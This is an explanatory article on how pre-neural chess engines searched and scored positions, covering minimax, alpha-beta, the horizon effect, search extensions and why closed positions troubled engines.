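# Anti-computer chess strategy and the horizon effect in engines before neural networks

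## How did chess programs choose a move before neural networks?

Anti-computer play means choosing chess moves because a program handles the resulting positions badly, even if those moves are not the best ones against a person. Players relied on it from the late 1970s to about 2008, while programs rose from strong amateur level to beating world champions. The players usually aimed for a closed position, with locked pawns, few captures and slow manoeuvring. The programs calculated far more than any human could, but each stopped looking ahead at some point and gave the position it had reached a numerical score, which could be badly wrong.

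An engine is a program that chooses chess moves. Nearly all the engines of those three decades shared one basic design.

### Looking ahead

The design goes back to Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) began by explaining why a computer cannot calculate every possible game. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120. A machine that checked one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

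The possible moves and replies form a game tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch to a new position, which has branches of its own. A move by one side is called a ply, and two plies make a full move. Arthur Samuel introduced the term in a 1959 paper on a checkers program. An engine cannot follow the tree to the end of the game, so it searches a set number of plies, called the search depth. It then scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, a formula that rates a position without looking further ahead. Scores are usually measured in pawns, with positive scores favoring White and negative scores favoring Black.

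The program then uses the minimax rule to choose a move from the scores at the bottom of the tree. Shannon illustrated the rule with a tree two plies deep, in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The table below uses invented scores that give the same three results as Shannon's.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | What White can count on |
|---|---|---|
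| A | +1, +4, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, +5 | −7 |
| C | +3, −6, 0 | −6 |

Black wants a low score and will pick the lowest in each row. White therefore compares +1, −7 and −6, and plays A. The +5 in row B does not affect the choice, because Black would never allow it. In a deeper tree the engine works upwards from the bottom in the same way, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

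In minimax search, an engine models its opponent as a copy of itself that makes no mistakes, as Lai (2015) explains in *Giraffe*. This is prudent, since counting on blunders is risky. It also means that the engine ranks the opponent's moves by its own formula, so a human who values positions differently will keep playing moves that the engine ranked low.

### What alpha-beta saves

Plain minimax scores all nine positions in the table. Alpha-beta, the method that practically every engine used, gets the same answer by scoring fewer. Suppose the engine takes the moves in order. Row A gives +1. In row B, Black's first reply scores −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7, so B cannot beat A, and the engine skips the other two replies. In row C, the first reply (+3) does not rule the move out, but the second (−6) does. The engine has scored six positions instead of nine, and it still plays A.

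The saving depends on the order. Had −6 come first in row C, five positions would have been enough. Had the engine started with White's worst move and Black's weakest replies, it would have scored all nine. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives the general best case, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975. With w moves in every position and a depth of d plies, the smallest possible number of scored positions is

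w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round half of d up and down. For the small tree this is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For chess, with Marsland's average of about 35 moves per position and a depth of eight plies, minimax would score about 2.25 trillion positions and alpha-beta, at best, about 3 million. That is roughly a square root, and it lets an engine search about twice as deep in the same time.

No engine can reach the best case every time, because it would have to know the best move before searching for it. Engines came close by trying captures early and by searching first to one ply, then to two, then to three, each time starting with the moves that had done best in the previous round. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) tested three strong game programs, including the chess engine Phoenix. At well-searched positions where a cut-off occurred, the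 first move tried produced it more than 90 to 95 per cent of the time. The paper also reports earlier measurements for two chess machines. Belle, which had purpose-built chess hardware, searched within 2.2 times the minimum, and its later rival Hitech searched within 1.5 times. By the 1980s, better move ordering alone could improve engines only a little.

### Putting a number on a position

The scores at the bottom of the tree determine all the others. Shannon's evaluation function gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It gives the king 200, so that losing it outweighs everything else. It subtracts half a point for each doubled pawn (one standing behind another of its own colour), each isolated pawn (one with no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file) and each backward pawn (one that has fallen behind its neighbours and cannot safely catch up). It adds a tenth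 of a point for each legal move, as a crude measure of mobility. The score is White's total minus Black's.

In this example, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on a2, b2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on a8 and pawns on a7, b7, e7, f7, f6 and h7. Black is a pawn ahead but has doubled f-pawns, an isolated h-pawn and no g-pawn to shelter the king. Shannon listed weak pawns near the king among the terms worth adding but did not specify a weight for them, so the 0.3 in the last line is only illustrative.

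| Term | Weight | White | Black | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pawns | 1 | 5 | 6 | −1.0 |
| Doubled, isolated or backward pawns | −0.5 | 0 | 2 | +1.0 |
| Legal moves | 0.1 | 24 | 17 | +0.7 |
| Pawns missing in front of the king | −0.3 | 0 | 1 | +0.3 |
| Total | | | | +1.0 |

The formula rates White as the equivalent of a pawn up, although White is a pawn down. This result depends entirely on the weights, and Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 rough estimates. Marsland describes engines whose programmers made material outweigh all the positional terms combined, and such an engine would rate Black higher here. The table also doesn't account for plans, so the total would be the same whether or not White could attack the weak pawns.

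Later engines' evaluation functions had many more terms but kept much the same form. Lai's inventory of Stockfish, the strongest engine of 2015 and then still hand-written, includes bonuses for particular pieces on particular squares, for threats against undefended pieces and for safe space behind a player's own lines. According to Schaeffer (2001), simple weighted sums of easily identified features were the mainstay of game programs for decades, because programmers gave up quality of knowledge for speed. An engine runs its evaluation function millions of times per move, so with every refinement it examines fewer positions and searches less deeply. When Belle beat the more selective program Chaos in a play-off for the 1980 world computer title, Marsland took it as perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge.

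### Depth, speed and rating

How deep did these engines get? Each extra ply multiplies the work by some factor b, the effective branching factor. An engine that searches N positions therefore reaches a depth of about

d ≈ ln N / ln b

Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, puts the effective branching factor b at about 6 for an engine that relies on alpha-beta cut-offs alone, which is close to the square root of 35. Dawn's *Kramnik trounces Deep Fritz* (2002) gives the speed of Deep Fritz, a leading commercial engine of the time, as 3.5 million moves a second. At three minutes a move, a normal average in tournament games, N = 3.5 million × 180 = 630 million positions. The search depth is then d = ln N / ln b ≈ 20.26 / 1.79, or about 11.3 plies, which is between five and six moves by each side.

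Doubling the speed adds ln 2 / ln 6, or 0.39 of a ply, to the depth, and a full extra ply requires a machine six times as fast. Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer, searched about 200 million positions a second in 1997, some 57 times the figure for Deep Fritz. By the formula, its depth was only 2.3 plies greater, or 13.6, which agrees fairly well with the depth of 13 in a 1998 chart cited by Regan. The estimate is rough because engines searched some lines more deeply than others, and because selective search, which cuts or shortens unpromising lines, pushed b well below 6 over the years.

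To turn depth into results, chess uses the Elo rating, a number for playing strength. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a win worth one point and a draw half. For D = 200, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316 and E is 1/1.316, or 76 per cent: 7.6 points from ten games. Regan gives 2200 as the informal threshold for a master and 2500 as the requirement for a grandmaster. Ken Thompson, who built Belle with Joe Condon, played the machine against itself at different depths and found a gain of about 200 points per extra ply, though a follow-up experiment showed the gain shrinking beyond depth seven. At 200 points per ply, a doubling of speed would bring about 77 points.

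The formula may be less reliable when it pairs a human with an engine. Regan counts only a few hundred notable human–computer games under tournament conditions in 40 years, and games between engines do not connect their ratings to the human scale. The expected score is also an average over the positions the two players reach, so an opponent who can repeatedly bring about one kind of position may do much better than the ratings predict.

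### The opening book

An engine normally plays the first moves of a game from an opening book, a stored list of moves that humans have already tested, instead of calculating them. Shannon proposed storing a few hundred standard openings and denied that this was cheating, since masters also play the opening from memory. The engine starts calculating when the stored line runs out or the opponent plays a move that is not in the book. Many engines indexed the book by position, so they could still use it when the same position arose from a different order of moves.

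Shannon warned that if a machine always played the same move in the same position, an opponent who had beaten it once could repeat the game and win every time. He suggested adding an element of chance, both in choosing the opening and in choosing between moves with nearly equal scores. Even with chance added, an opening book can lead the engine into a type of position that suits human masters and that the engine's evaluation function misjudges.

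### Where the method goes wrong

After an engine of this kind leaves its opening book, it can choose a bad move because it stops searching at the wrong point or because it scores the position there incorrectly.

Shannon's example of a bad place to stop searching is the middle of a queen exchange. If the last ply of the search is White's queen taking Black's, White is a queen ahead in the material count, even though Black recaptures on the next move. Programmers dealt with the crude cases by adding a quiescence search, a short extra search, mostly of captures, before the engine scores a position. But Lai points out that every search has a last ply, however deep it goes. The horizon effect occurs when an engine picks a bad move because the real consequence lies just past that ply.

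An engine that searches every capture to the end can still choose a bad move if it scores the resulting position wrongly. Marsland describes the deciding game of a North American computer championship, in which the engine Nuchess had a good position against Cray Blitz and took a pawn with its rook. A forced series of exchanges then left Cray Blitz with an unstoppable pawn on a7. In that line the pawn could become a queen 13 plies after the rook's capture at the earliest, beyond the estimated search depth of even Deep Fritz nearly two decades later. Each of Marsland's possible explanations is that Nuchess lacked some knowledge about the value of pawns that people recognise at a glance.

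Sometimes the score gave the engine no goal to play toward. In a 1979 game against Chaos, the engine Duchess made 21 reversible bishop moves in a row before officials stopped play after move 111 and adjudicated the result. Marsland judged that Duchess lacked a plan and that search could discover little in that position.

In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) describes the same problem from the designer's side, explaining that a chess computer optimises exactly what its programmers told it to optimise and sometimes behaves very oddly as a result. Faster hardware lets the program search further ahead, but this corrects a wrong score only if the trouble leads to lost material within the extra plies. In a locked position, that can take 20 moves or more.

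## What is the horizon effect and how does it produce bad moves?

The horizon effect occurs when an engine finds a loss within its search and gives up extra material on moves that delay the loss past its last ply, where it no longer affects the score. The loss still happens, and the engine is also down the extra material. In the forum thread *Horizon effect*, H. G. Muller reserves the term for these pointless sacrifices. Muller considers it a different problem when the bad outcome is so remote that the engine can miss it without sacrificing anything, as with a plan longer than any search.

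According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect*, Gary Boos, who worked on a program called Mr. Turk, spoke in 1971 of an "ostrich effect" in fixed-depth searches. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion turned computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, later gave the effect its lasting name. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) traced the errors to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rules for ending a search. In his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving*, Berliner (1974) worked through the mechanism on small examples.

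### Two searches with different rules

The engines Berliner studied searched both quiet moves and captures to a fixed depth, then ran a quiescence search that typically covered only captures. In the quiescence search, either side could also stop capturing and keep the current score, since no player is obliged to take a defended piece.

The horizon effect arises because the quiescence search leaves out quiet moves that the regular search includes. Suppose a threat depends on one quiet move, such as a pawn advance that attacks a trapped piece. If the advance falls within the regular search, the engine finds it and counts the loss. If it falls one ply later, the quiescence search leaves it out, and the piece looks safe. Berliner wrote that whatever the evaluation cannot detect "does not exist as far as the program is concerned". An engine can therefore push the advance beyond the regular search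 by changing the order of moves. Because it picks the line with the highest score, it will choose an order that hides the loss whenever the delaying moves lower the score by less than the loss would.

Berliner's main example is a trapped bishop. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) gives the moves in modern notation. Frederic Friedel, a science journalist who later co-founded the chess company ChessBase, first published the article in German in 1983. White's bishop stands on a4, where a black pawn on b5 attacks it. If it retreats to b3, Black's c-pawn advances to c4 and attacks it again. The bishop has no way out, and a human player sees this at a glance.

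Now let an engine search three plies, followed by captures. The table counts material with Shannon's values (bishop or knight 3, pawn 1).

| Regular search (three plies) | Captures that follow | Result for White |
|---|---|---|
| 1.Bb3 c4 2.Bxc4 | 2...bxc4 | Bishop for a pawn: −2 |
| 1.e5 bxa4 2.exf6 | None counted | Bishop for a knight: 0 |
| 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 | None that wins a piece | One pawn lost: −1 |

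The push 1.e5 attacks a black knight on f6. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so the engine expects Black to take the pawn instead. That line scores −1, which is better for White than −2, so the engine plays 1.e5.

The engine gives up a pawn without making the bishop any safer. If the bishop retreats immediately, Black's ...c4 comes at ply two, inside the regular search. After 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3, ...c4 comes at ply four, where the engine considers only captures and so misses this quiet move.

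Once Black has taken the pawn, the engine searches again, and the threat is back within three plies. Berliner had little doubt that it would play 2.Rxd7 next, giving up a rook for a bishop. After 2...Nxd7 3.Bb3, the search again ends with the bishop's retreat. With a rook worth 5 points, this exchange loses 2, the same as losing the bishop for a pawn, but an engine that values bishops even slightly above 3 will choose the rook sacrifice. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a large advantage into a hopeless position.

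### How much an engine will pay

A forcing move and its reply use up two plies. Say that the quiet move that dooms a piece comes at ply k, and that the regular search is d plies deep. To hide the loss the engine has to insert n forcing pairs, where

k + 2n > d

In the bishop example k is 2 and d is 3, so one pair is enough. With a five-ply search, the engine would need two. If the pawn push and the rook sacrifice were the only diversions, they would lose 3 points together, more than the 2 at stake, so the engine would give up the bishop and keep the rest. A deeper search therefore helps, because the engine has to give up more material to hide a loss. It helps least when the doomed piece is valuable and the diversions lose little material.

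Marsland gives an example based on a study by Hermann Kaindl. Black's queen on g7 stands on the long diagonal between White's bishop on a1 and Black's king on h8. The queen cannot leave the diagonal, so Black's best option is to take the bishop with it and let White's king recapture, a net loss of 6 points if the queen is worth 9. But Black also has pawns that can block the diagonal on b2, c3, d4 and e5. The bishop takes each of them in turn, which uses up eight plies. An eight-ply search that follows only captures can end there, with Black down four pawns instead of 6 points and the queen still on the board, even though the bishop on e5 still attacks it.

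Robert Hyatt, one of the programmers of Cray Blitz, the 1983 world computer champion, recalls a famous case of the horizon effect from an early computer tournament (*Re: What is horizon effect?*, 2006). One program had won a piece but could not avoid giving it back. It gave up a pawn to postpone the recapture, because a piece less a pawn still left it 2 points ahead. It made the same choice on each following move until it had no pawns left to give. It then lost the piece anyway, so what would have been an even trade became a lost game.

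Hyatt insists that the effect does not happen just because the search is too shallow, but also because the search exploits its own depth limit. This fairly describes the arithmetic, although no programmer wrote a rule telling an engine to hide anything. Minimax looks for the best score at the last ply, and a position scores better before a loss than after it.

### Taking a gain too early

Berliner called the cases described so far the negative horizon effect. In the positive horizon effect, which earlier writers had largely overlooked, an engine takes a gain at once that it could have had later in a better form, because it does not count gains that lie beyond its search.

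In one of Berliner's positions, White has a bishop, a knight and a pawn on d6, two steps from becoming a queen, and Black has a knight that can stop it. A three-ply search chooses 1.d7. Black has to give up the knight with 1...Nxd7, and 2.Nxd7 leaves White 2 points better off. White then has to force checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which Berliner calls a formidable task. The right plan is 1.Be5 and 2.Bd4, which Black cannot prevent. It lets the pawn become a queen without Black trading the knight for it. But the new queen would appear beyond the third ply, so a three-ply engine finds no gain in the bishop moves and plays 1.d7 to win the knight.

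The horizon effect can also make an engine play two moves in the wrong order. In one example, White can exchange pawns to open the h-file for a rook, and Black can never prevent this. A good player moves the rook to h1 first and opens the file when it is useful. A three-ply engine exchanges pawns first, because its rook then reaches h1 on the last ply and the engine scores White as controlling an open file. The search ends one ply before Black's reply, a rook to h8. If White plays the rook move first, the search includes Black's answer and the score drops, so the engine rejects the better order.

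Berliner attributed these two mistakes to the engine's lack of knowledge that a gain it had found might be worth more later, not to its search. He thought that even a five-ply search could not be expected to solve the passed-pawn position. He wanted programs to hold a pawn that is sure to promote in reserve until they had surveyed the ways of using it.

The distinction between the two effects is not very firm. In a third position, White would like a knight on e5, but Black can drive it away immediately. A five-ply engine first exchanges a pair of pawns and a pair of rooks, so that the knight reaches e5 on the fifth ply and appears to stay there. Berliner classifies this as the positive effect, although his definition of the negative effect also covers diversions that make an unachievable result look achievable. The errors with the knight and the bishop on a4 have the same cause, because in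 both the engine uses forcing moves to push an opponent's quiet reply beyond its search depth. In the passed pawn example, by contrast, the moves the engine examined were sound, but the final score included no credit for waiting.

### Why a longer search is not a cure

Richard Greenblatt, who wrote the program Mac Hack at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, had already found a partial remedy. Whenever the search found a new best line, the program followed it for two more plies to check that the advantage remained. A group at Northwestern University used the same check. The check works on the trapped bishop. After 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3, the extra plies include 2...c4, so the capture search finds the loss and the engine rejects the line.

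Searching two plies is enough to expose a threat that needs one quiet move, but not one that needs two. Berliner thought that programmers seldom noticed this problem because their programs played at a level where such threats were rare and other mistakes did far more damage. He concluded that shifting the horizon could not deal with the effect adequately, and remarked that it is fairly easy to construct an example for any given depth.

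Programmers were still arguing 25 years later about how much deeper search helped. In a 1998 exchange preserved on the Chessprogramming wiki, someone suggested, half-jokingly, that the only thing to do was to get faster. Amir Ban, co-author of the engine Junior, replied that exposure to horizon effects usually limits an engine's strength more than the depth it can reach, and that searching deeper in general is a poor way to reduce the damage. Hyatt, writing in 2006, gave depth more credit. He said the effect was very common when engines searched four or five plies in the 1970s, but much less obvious, though still present, at the depths reached by 2006. The two views are compatible. Extra depth across the whole tree makes a loss harder to hide, but the engine spends time searching deeper in every line, including the great majority in which nothing is being hidden.

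Berliner's remedy for the negative effect was to make the regular search and the quiescence search follow the same rules, so that an engine would gain nothing by moving a problem from one to the other. Another possibility was to keep a description of every threat found during the search and look for those threats again before scoring a position. Berliner used the first approach in a program called CAPS-II, which examined very few moves in each position and regularly searched ten plies deep, compared with five for the best programs of the day. It solved some hard tactical problems but did not play a good complete game, partly because it had no positional knowledge for evaluating positions or playing endings.

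### Extra plies for forcing lines

Most other programmers kept the two searches and tried to narrow the gap between them. The obvious way was to include more kinds of move in the quiescence search. Marsland lists replies to check, advances of pawns close to promotion and selected checks as candidates, but says that engines often examined the pawn moves and checks only in simple endgames, where searching them took little computation. Even then, the quiescence searches of 1991 were poor at handling forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and threats of checkmate, because both usually begin with a quiet move. Including every quiet move would turn the quiescence search into a second regular search, with no natural place to stop.

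Search extensions instead deepen the regular search, restoring some of the plies that forcing moves use up. Checks are the most useful delaying moves because the opponent has to answer them, even when they could otherwise capture a queen. With a check extension, the engine searches one ply deeper for each check in a line. This helps it find longer checkmates, but Hyatt considers that less important than exposing losses that a series of checks would otherwise hide.

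A check and its answer normally use two plies, and the extension gives one back, so each pair still brings the end of the search one ply closer. With eight plies left, an ordinary search would run out after four checks, and a search with the extension would run out after eight. Enough checks can therefore still push the loss beyond the end of the search. Hyatt also describes a recapture extension, which does the same for captures that the opponent has to answer by recapturing. 2.Rxd7, the diversion Berliner expected, is a capture of this kind. Neither extension applies to 1.e5, which was a quiet pawn move when White played it, or to the pawns that block the diagonal in Marsland's position.

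Singular extensions are more general, because they do not depend on the type of move. The idea came from a 1986 tournament game between the programs Bebe and Lachex. Both had entered a long sequence in which each side had only one good move at every turn, and neither had calculated who would come out ahead. Feng-hsiung Hsu, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon and later the designer of Deep Blue's chips, proposed searching deeper wherever there is only one good reply. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) explains the idea with a trapped bishop. As the search gets closer to the capture, the defender has fewer and fewer good replies. The extension adds depth when only one is left, just before the bishop is lost.

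An engine cannot know in advance that a move is the only good one. As the Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions* explains, it first searches the alternatives to a reduced depth and checks whether any of them comes within a set margin of the best move. If none does, the engine treats the best move as singular and searches it again, more deeply. The test takes time, and it misses cases in which several delaying moves are equally good. In Marsland's queen position, Black can start by giving up a pawn to block on any of four squares, so no single block scores well above the others.

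Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) argued that singular extensions, more than raw speed, explained why ChipTest won the 1987 North American computer championship. They had invented the method, and ChipTest was also very fast, searching 400,000 to 500,000 positions a second. Beal and Smith (1995) independently tested several extension rules on a fixed set of positions, separately and in combination, and counted how many positions each version had to examine. Singular extensions helped a plain fixed-depth search a great deal, but they made things worse in a search that already had check extensions, recapture extensions and null moves, a technique that cuts a line short if one side could skip a turn and still stand well. The different extensions evidently catch many of the same errors, so singular extensions, which take more computation than the others, may not be worth adding to them. Because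 the test used one set of positions and one way of counting, it does not establish how much singular extensions help in games.

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe the most elaborate attempt to counter the effect. Ideally, they write, an engine would add two full plies for every forcing move and forced reply, so that delaying moves used up no depth. In practice this nearly always makes the search endless. Deep Blue therefore added fractional extensions, such as 1.75 plies for a strongly forcing pair. Each such pair would then use only a quarter of a ply, and it would take 32 pairs to exhaust eight plies.

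Even fractional extensions would have lengthened too many lines, so Deep Blue saved the fractions as credit and extended the search only after a line had built up more than two plies' worth. A line therefore needed a series of forcing moves, not just an isolated check, to earn extra depth. Each side had its own credit, and when one side used some, the other lost the same amount. The designers found that this selective searching typically reduced the search depth in ordinary lines by two plies. It also allowed a search with a nominal depth of 12 plies to follow some lines to an estimated 40.

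Deep Blue still had the gap that Berliner had identified. Its main processors searched the upper part of the tree with the credit system, then passed positions to the chess chips, which searched the last four or five plies under simpler rules and finished with a quiescence search. Campbell and colleagues, citing Berliner, acknowledge that using two different searches can itself lead to horizon effects. They made the chips' quiescence search consider much more than captures. It could try a limited number of dangerous checks, and go a ply deeper after a pawn reached the seventh rank or when one side had several undefended pieces under attack. The amount of searching these additions required varied so much that the machine abandoned any chip search that passed 8,000 positions and moved more of the work back to the main processors.

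### Friedel's test positions

The commercial chess computers of the early 1980s had far fewer resources than Deep Blue. Some of their programmers had begun to make them search suspicious lines a few plies deeper, but did not always say how. In *Darkness on the Horizon (2)*, Friedel (2020) describes devising test positions to infer from each program's moves how it worked.

In one example, a white bishop attacks a black rook along the long diagonal. Black wins easily by giving up the rook, and modern engines find a forced mate in 14 or 15 moves. Many programs of 1983 tried to save the rook by blocking the diagonal with a pawn on f6, then on e5, d4 and c3. The bishop took all four pawns, and the game was a draw. Four pawns are normally worth less than a rook, but these pawns would have won the game.

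In a more extreme position, White advances the a-pawn to make it a queen. Black can ignore it and win with 1.a4 Kf2 2.a5 Ke3 3.a6 e4. Several programs instead pushed one pawn after another into the path of White's bishop to delay a promotion that did Black no harm. The bishop took pawns on f5, g6, e4, d3 and c2. A sixth pawn became a queen on b1, and the bishop took that as well. White could then force mate in eleven moves.

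The horizon effect can also produce the right move. Friedel gave one of the best table-top computers of 1983 a study by Leonid Kubbel, a composed position in which White wins with the surprising knight sacrifice 1.Nc6 and gives checkmate on the eleventh ply. The machine chose 1.Nc6 after about an hour and a half, which impressed Friedel because computers of the time could not look that far ahead. A reader, Timm Deeg, then moved White's king and knight to other squares and showed that the machine had not found the mate. Black was about to promote a pawn, and the sacrifice happened to push the promotion past the last ply the machine searched. When the machine was left to run overnight, it went back to a losing move. Such test positions are easy to misread because a correct first move does not show that the engine has found the idea behind it.

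Friedel's best-known position shows a person causing the horizon effect on purpose, whereas in the earlier cases it arose without help. His opponent, playing Black, was the CC Sensory 9, one of the most popular chess computers of 1983, set to level 3. Black has a knight stuck in the corner on h1, next to White's king on g2, and queenside pawns that will win the game once the black king reaches d4. If White takes the knight, Black plays 1...Ke5 and wins.

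Friedel played 1.Kf3, moving away from the knight but still guarding f2 and g3, the only squares it could go to. White now needed two moves to capture it. The machine searched the winning 1...Ke5 and found that 2.Kg2 would then win the knight. It played 1...c4 instead, giving up a pawn, because this delayed the capture beyond the end of its search.

After 2.Bxc4 the machine played 2...Ke5. This move still wins, but the machine had apparently chosen it because 3.Kg2 Kd4 would attack the bishop and so delay the loss of the knight again. White had to prevent this, and moved the bishop out of the king's reach with 3.Bg8. Now 3...Kd4 would have won, but the machine found that it would lose the knight and played 3...b3 instead. After 4.Bxb3 Kd4 5.Kg2 the position is a draw.

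The trick works only if White keeps the loss of the knight just inside the machine's search, where one pawn move that gives up little is enough to push it out. White has to do this again on every move, which requires a good idea of how far the machine looks ahead. Friedel explains that with the white king still on g2, the loss would have been too close for the machine to push out of its search, so it would have given up the knight and won the game. With the knight already captured, it would have had nothing to protect. Friedel says that the idea works on the lower levels and would fail against a person, for whom 1.Kf3 is a wasted move.

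These are also composed endings with few enough pieces that every alternative can be checked. Tournament games rarely have a trapped piece at exactly the right distance, and each extra ply or extension changes that distance. In a later retelling, ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales*, Friedel says it is almost impossible to trick today's computers this way.

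## Why were closed positions hard for engines that no longer made simple horizon mistakes?

By the 1990s, deeper searches and search extensions had made engines much less likely to give up pawn after pawn to postpone a loss. Engines still made mistakes in closed positions, and people often blamed the horizon effect for those too. The term covers three faults with different causes, and only one of them is the delaying of a loss that Berliner showed with the trapped bishop.

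| Fault | What goes wrong | What a few extra plies do |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a loss | The engine finds the loss and gives up material to push it past the last ply | Make the delay more expensive, and often prevent it |
| Missing a long plan | The plan takes more moves than the engine searches, so its result never enters the score | Nothing, until the search reaches the result |
| Scoring a position wrongly | The search reaches the position, but the evaluation function gives it the wrong value | Little, unless the error costs material within those plies |

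To deliberately make an engine delay a loss, a player has to know roughly how deep it searches, as Friedel did. A plan too long for the engine to search to the end works without that knowledge, and the engine's score for the position can stay wrong for a whole game.

In an article on chess planning, van Reek, Uiterwijk and van den Herik divide plans into short, medium and long. Short plans are mostly tactical, and medium ones are more or less what players call positional play. Engines handled short plans by calculation. For longer ones they relied on the evaluation function, which can imitate a plan by rewarding its steps. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Planning* gives the example of a bonus for a rook on an open file and another for a rook on the seventh rank. Together the bonuses lead an engine to move a rook down the file and into the opponent's position, even if its search is too short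 to show what the rook will do there.

In a 2005 forum exchange with Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, Michael Yee described a 1983 idea of Schaeffer's in which the program chose a plan before searching and then rewarded the moves that carried it out. A knight travelling from c1 to f5 might earn 4 units at e2, 8 at g3 and 16 at f5. Rajlich thought that any good idea of this kind could be included at least as well in the score of the position at the end of a search line. If so, an engine that misses a long plan does so partly because its evaluation function lacks the relevant knowledge. But the programmer has to add that knowledge in advance, and in a closed position the right square for a knight depends on which pawns are locked.

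### What locked pawns do to the score

In an open position, an 11-ply search finds captures in nearly every line, and the best move may score a whole pawn above the next. When the pawns are locked, most lines end with the same material they started with, so small evaluation terms decide the move. The forum thread *Endgame fortress handling* points out that scores shift slightly even when neither side can make progress, because the pieces' mobility, squares and attacks keep changing. The engine still plays the highest-scoring move, even if its lead is only a few hundredths of a pawn.

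A deeper search can make an engine play worse if it removes the differences in score that guide its choice of moves. Guid and Bratko's *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (2012) tested Rybka 2.1c, the highest-rated engine of 2006, in the ending of king and rook against a lone king, which beginners learn to win. At any search depth of four plies or more, Rybka gave every winning position the same score, 4.92, so the scores gave it no basis for choosing between safe moves. It was started from 100 positions in which it could force checkmate in 16 moves. Searching ten plies against perfect defence, it failed to win 19 of them within the 50 moves that the rules allow. With a two-ply search, where the scores still differed, it won every game from randomly chosen positions. Later versions did not have this problem, and the ending is played on an open board, unlike the closed positions discussed in this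 section.

In a closed position, aimless pawn moves do lasting damage because pawns cannot move back. If White has pawns on c4, d5 and e4 against Black's on c5, d6 and e5, White's natural pawn break is b4, supported by a pawn on a3. If Black captures on b4, White recaptures with the a-pawn and opens the a-file for the rook.

By Shannon's count of legal moves, at 0.1 each, a4 scores 0.1 higher than a3. The rook on a1 gains two squares after a4 but only one after a3, while the pawn has one move left in either case. If Black can delay the break beyond the engine's search depth, the engine may choose a4 for that tenth of a pawn, even though the a-pawn can then never support b4.

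In the thread *Here's an idea*, the programmer of the engine Joker reports working around this by raising the bonus for pawn moves only after more than 50 plies without a capture or a pawn move, so that Joker first tried to make progress with reversible moves. The same programmer advised against using the 50-move rule, which allows a draw after each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, to force an engine into action. Engines that took account of the rule made pointless sacrifices to restart the count, often turning a draw into a loss.

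### An attack that takes eight quiet moves

Suppose the centre is locked and a human playing Black starts an attack on White's king. The attack needs eight quiet preparatory moves: two to bring a knight round, two to bring a rook across, one to move Black's king out of the way and three pawn advances. On the ninth move a pawn captures and opens a file, and two moves later Black wins a rook. The engine plays White and searches 11 plies, then continues through captures.

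White's move is ply 1, so Black's eight preparatory moves fall on plies 2, 4 and so on up to 16. Black opens the file at ply 18 and captures the rook at ply 22. An 11-ply search covers only the first five preparatory moves and ends where there is nothing to capture, so the quiescence search adds nothing. The engine has to choose between an active move on the queenside and a defensive move that stops the attack. The scores below are invented.

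| White's move | Material at ply 11 | Mobility and placement | King's shelter | Engine's score | Material after ply 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active move | 0 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −5 |
| Defensive move | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |

The engine plays the active move, which scores a tenth of a pawn higher. Its search has found no loss, so it is not pushing one beyond its search horizon. Its predicted line also leaves out Black's attack, because its formula adds little to Black's score for the preparatory moves and minimax therefore selects other moves for Black.

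The engine does find the danger eventually. If Black has m preparatory moves left and White is to move, the rook falls at ply 2m + 6. An 11-ply search followed by captures can count a capture at ply 12 at the latest, so it finds the loss once

2m + 6 ≤ 12

which means that m is 3 or less. Black has by then made five of the eight moves, and White has m + 1, or four, moves before the file opens. If four moves are enough to organise a defence, the engine survives. If White's pieces need five, because they have to find a way round their own locked pawns, the discovery comes one move too late.

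Searching deeper helps here, since every two extra plies give one more move of warning. But finding the loss at the very start would take ten extra plies. At an effective branching factor of 6, that requires a machine 6^10, or about 60 million, times as fast.

Engines can find long lines much more easily when the moves are forcing. Berliner gives a mating combination that starts with a queen sacrifice and takes ten moves, or 19 plies, far beyond the reach of the five-ply programs of 1974. But White gives check on each of the first eight moves, so a later engine that added a ply for every check would need a nominal depth of only about 11 to find it. The same engine would miss the eight-move attack, because quiet preparatory moves don't trigger extensions.

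### Berliner's king march

An engine also needs long plans of its own. Berliner illustrated this with an ending where White can move only the king and a pawn on f6, because the other white pawns are blocked. Advancing the f-pawn loses it. Berliner predicted that every program of the time would find this in a five-ply search and then play the king to e3, the most central square available.

On the next move, the king already stands on its highest-scoring square, so any move lowers the score. The program therefore looks for the smallest drop, which is on d2 or f3. Berliner called this hill climbing, because a climber who only steps upwards stops at the top of the nearest hill, even if a much higher one is across the valley.

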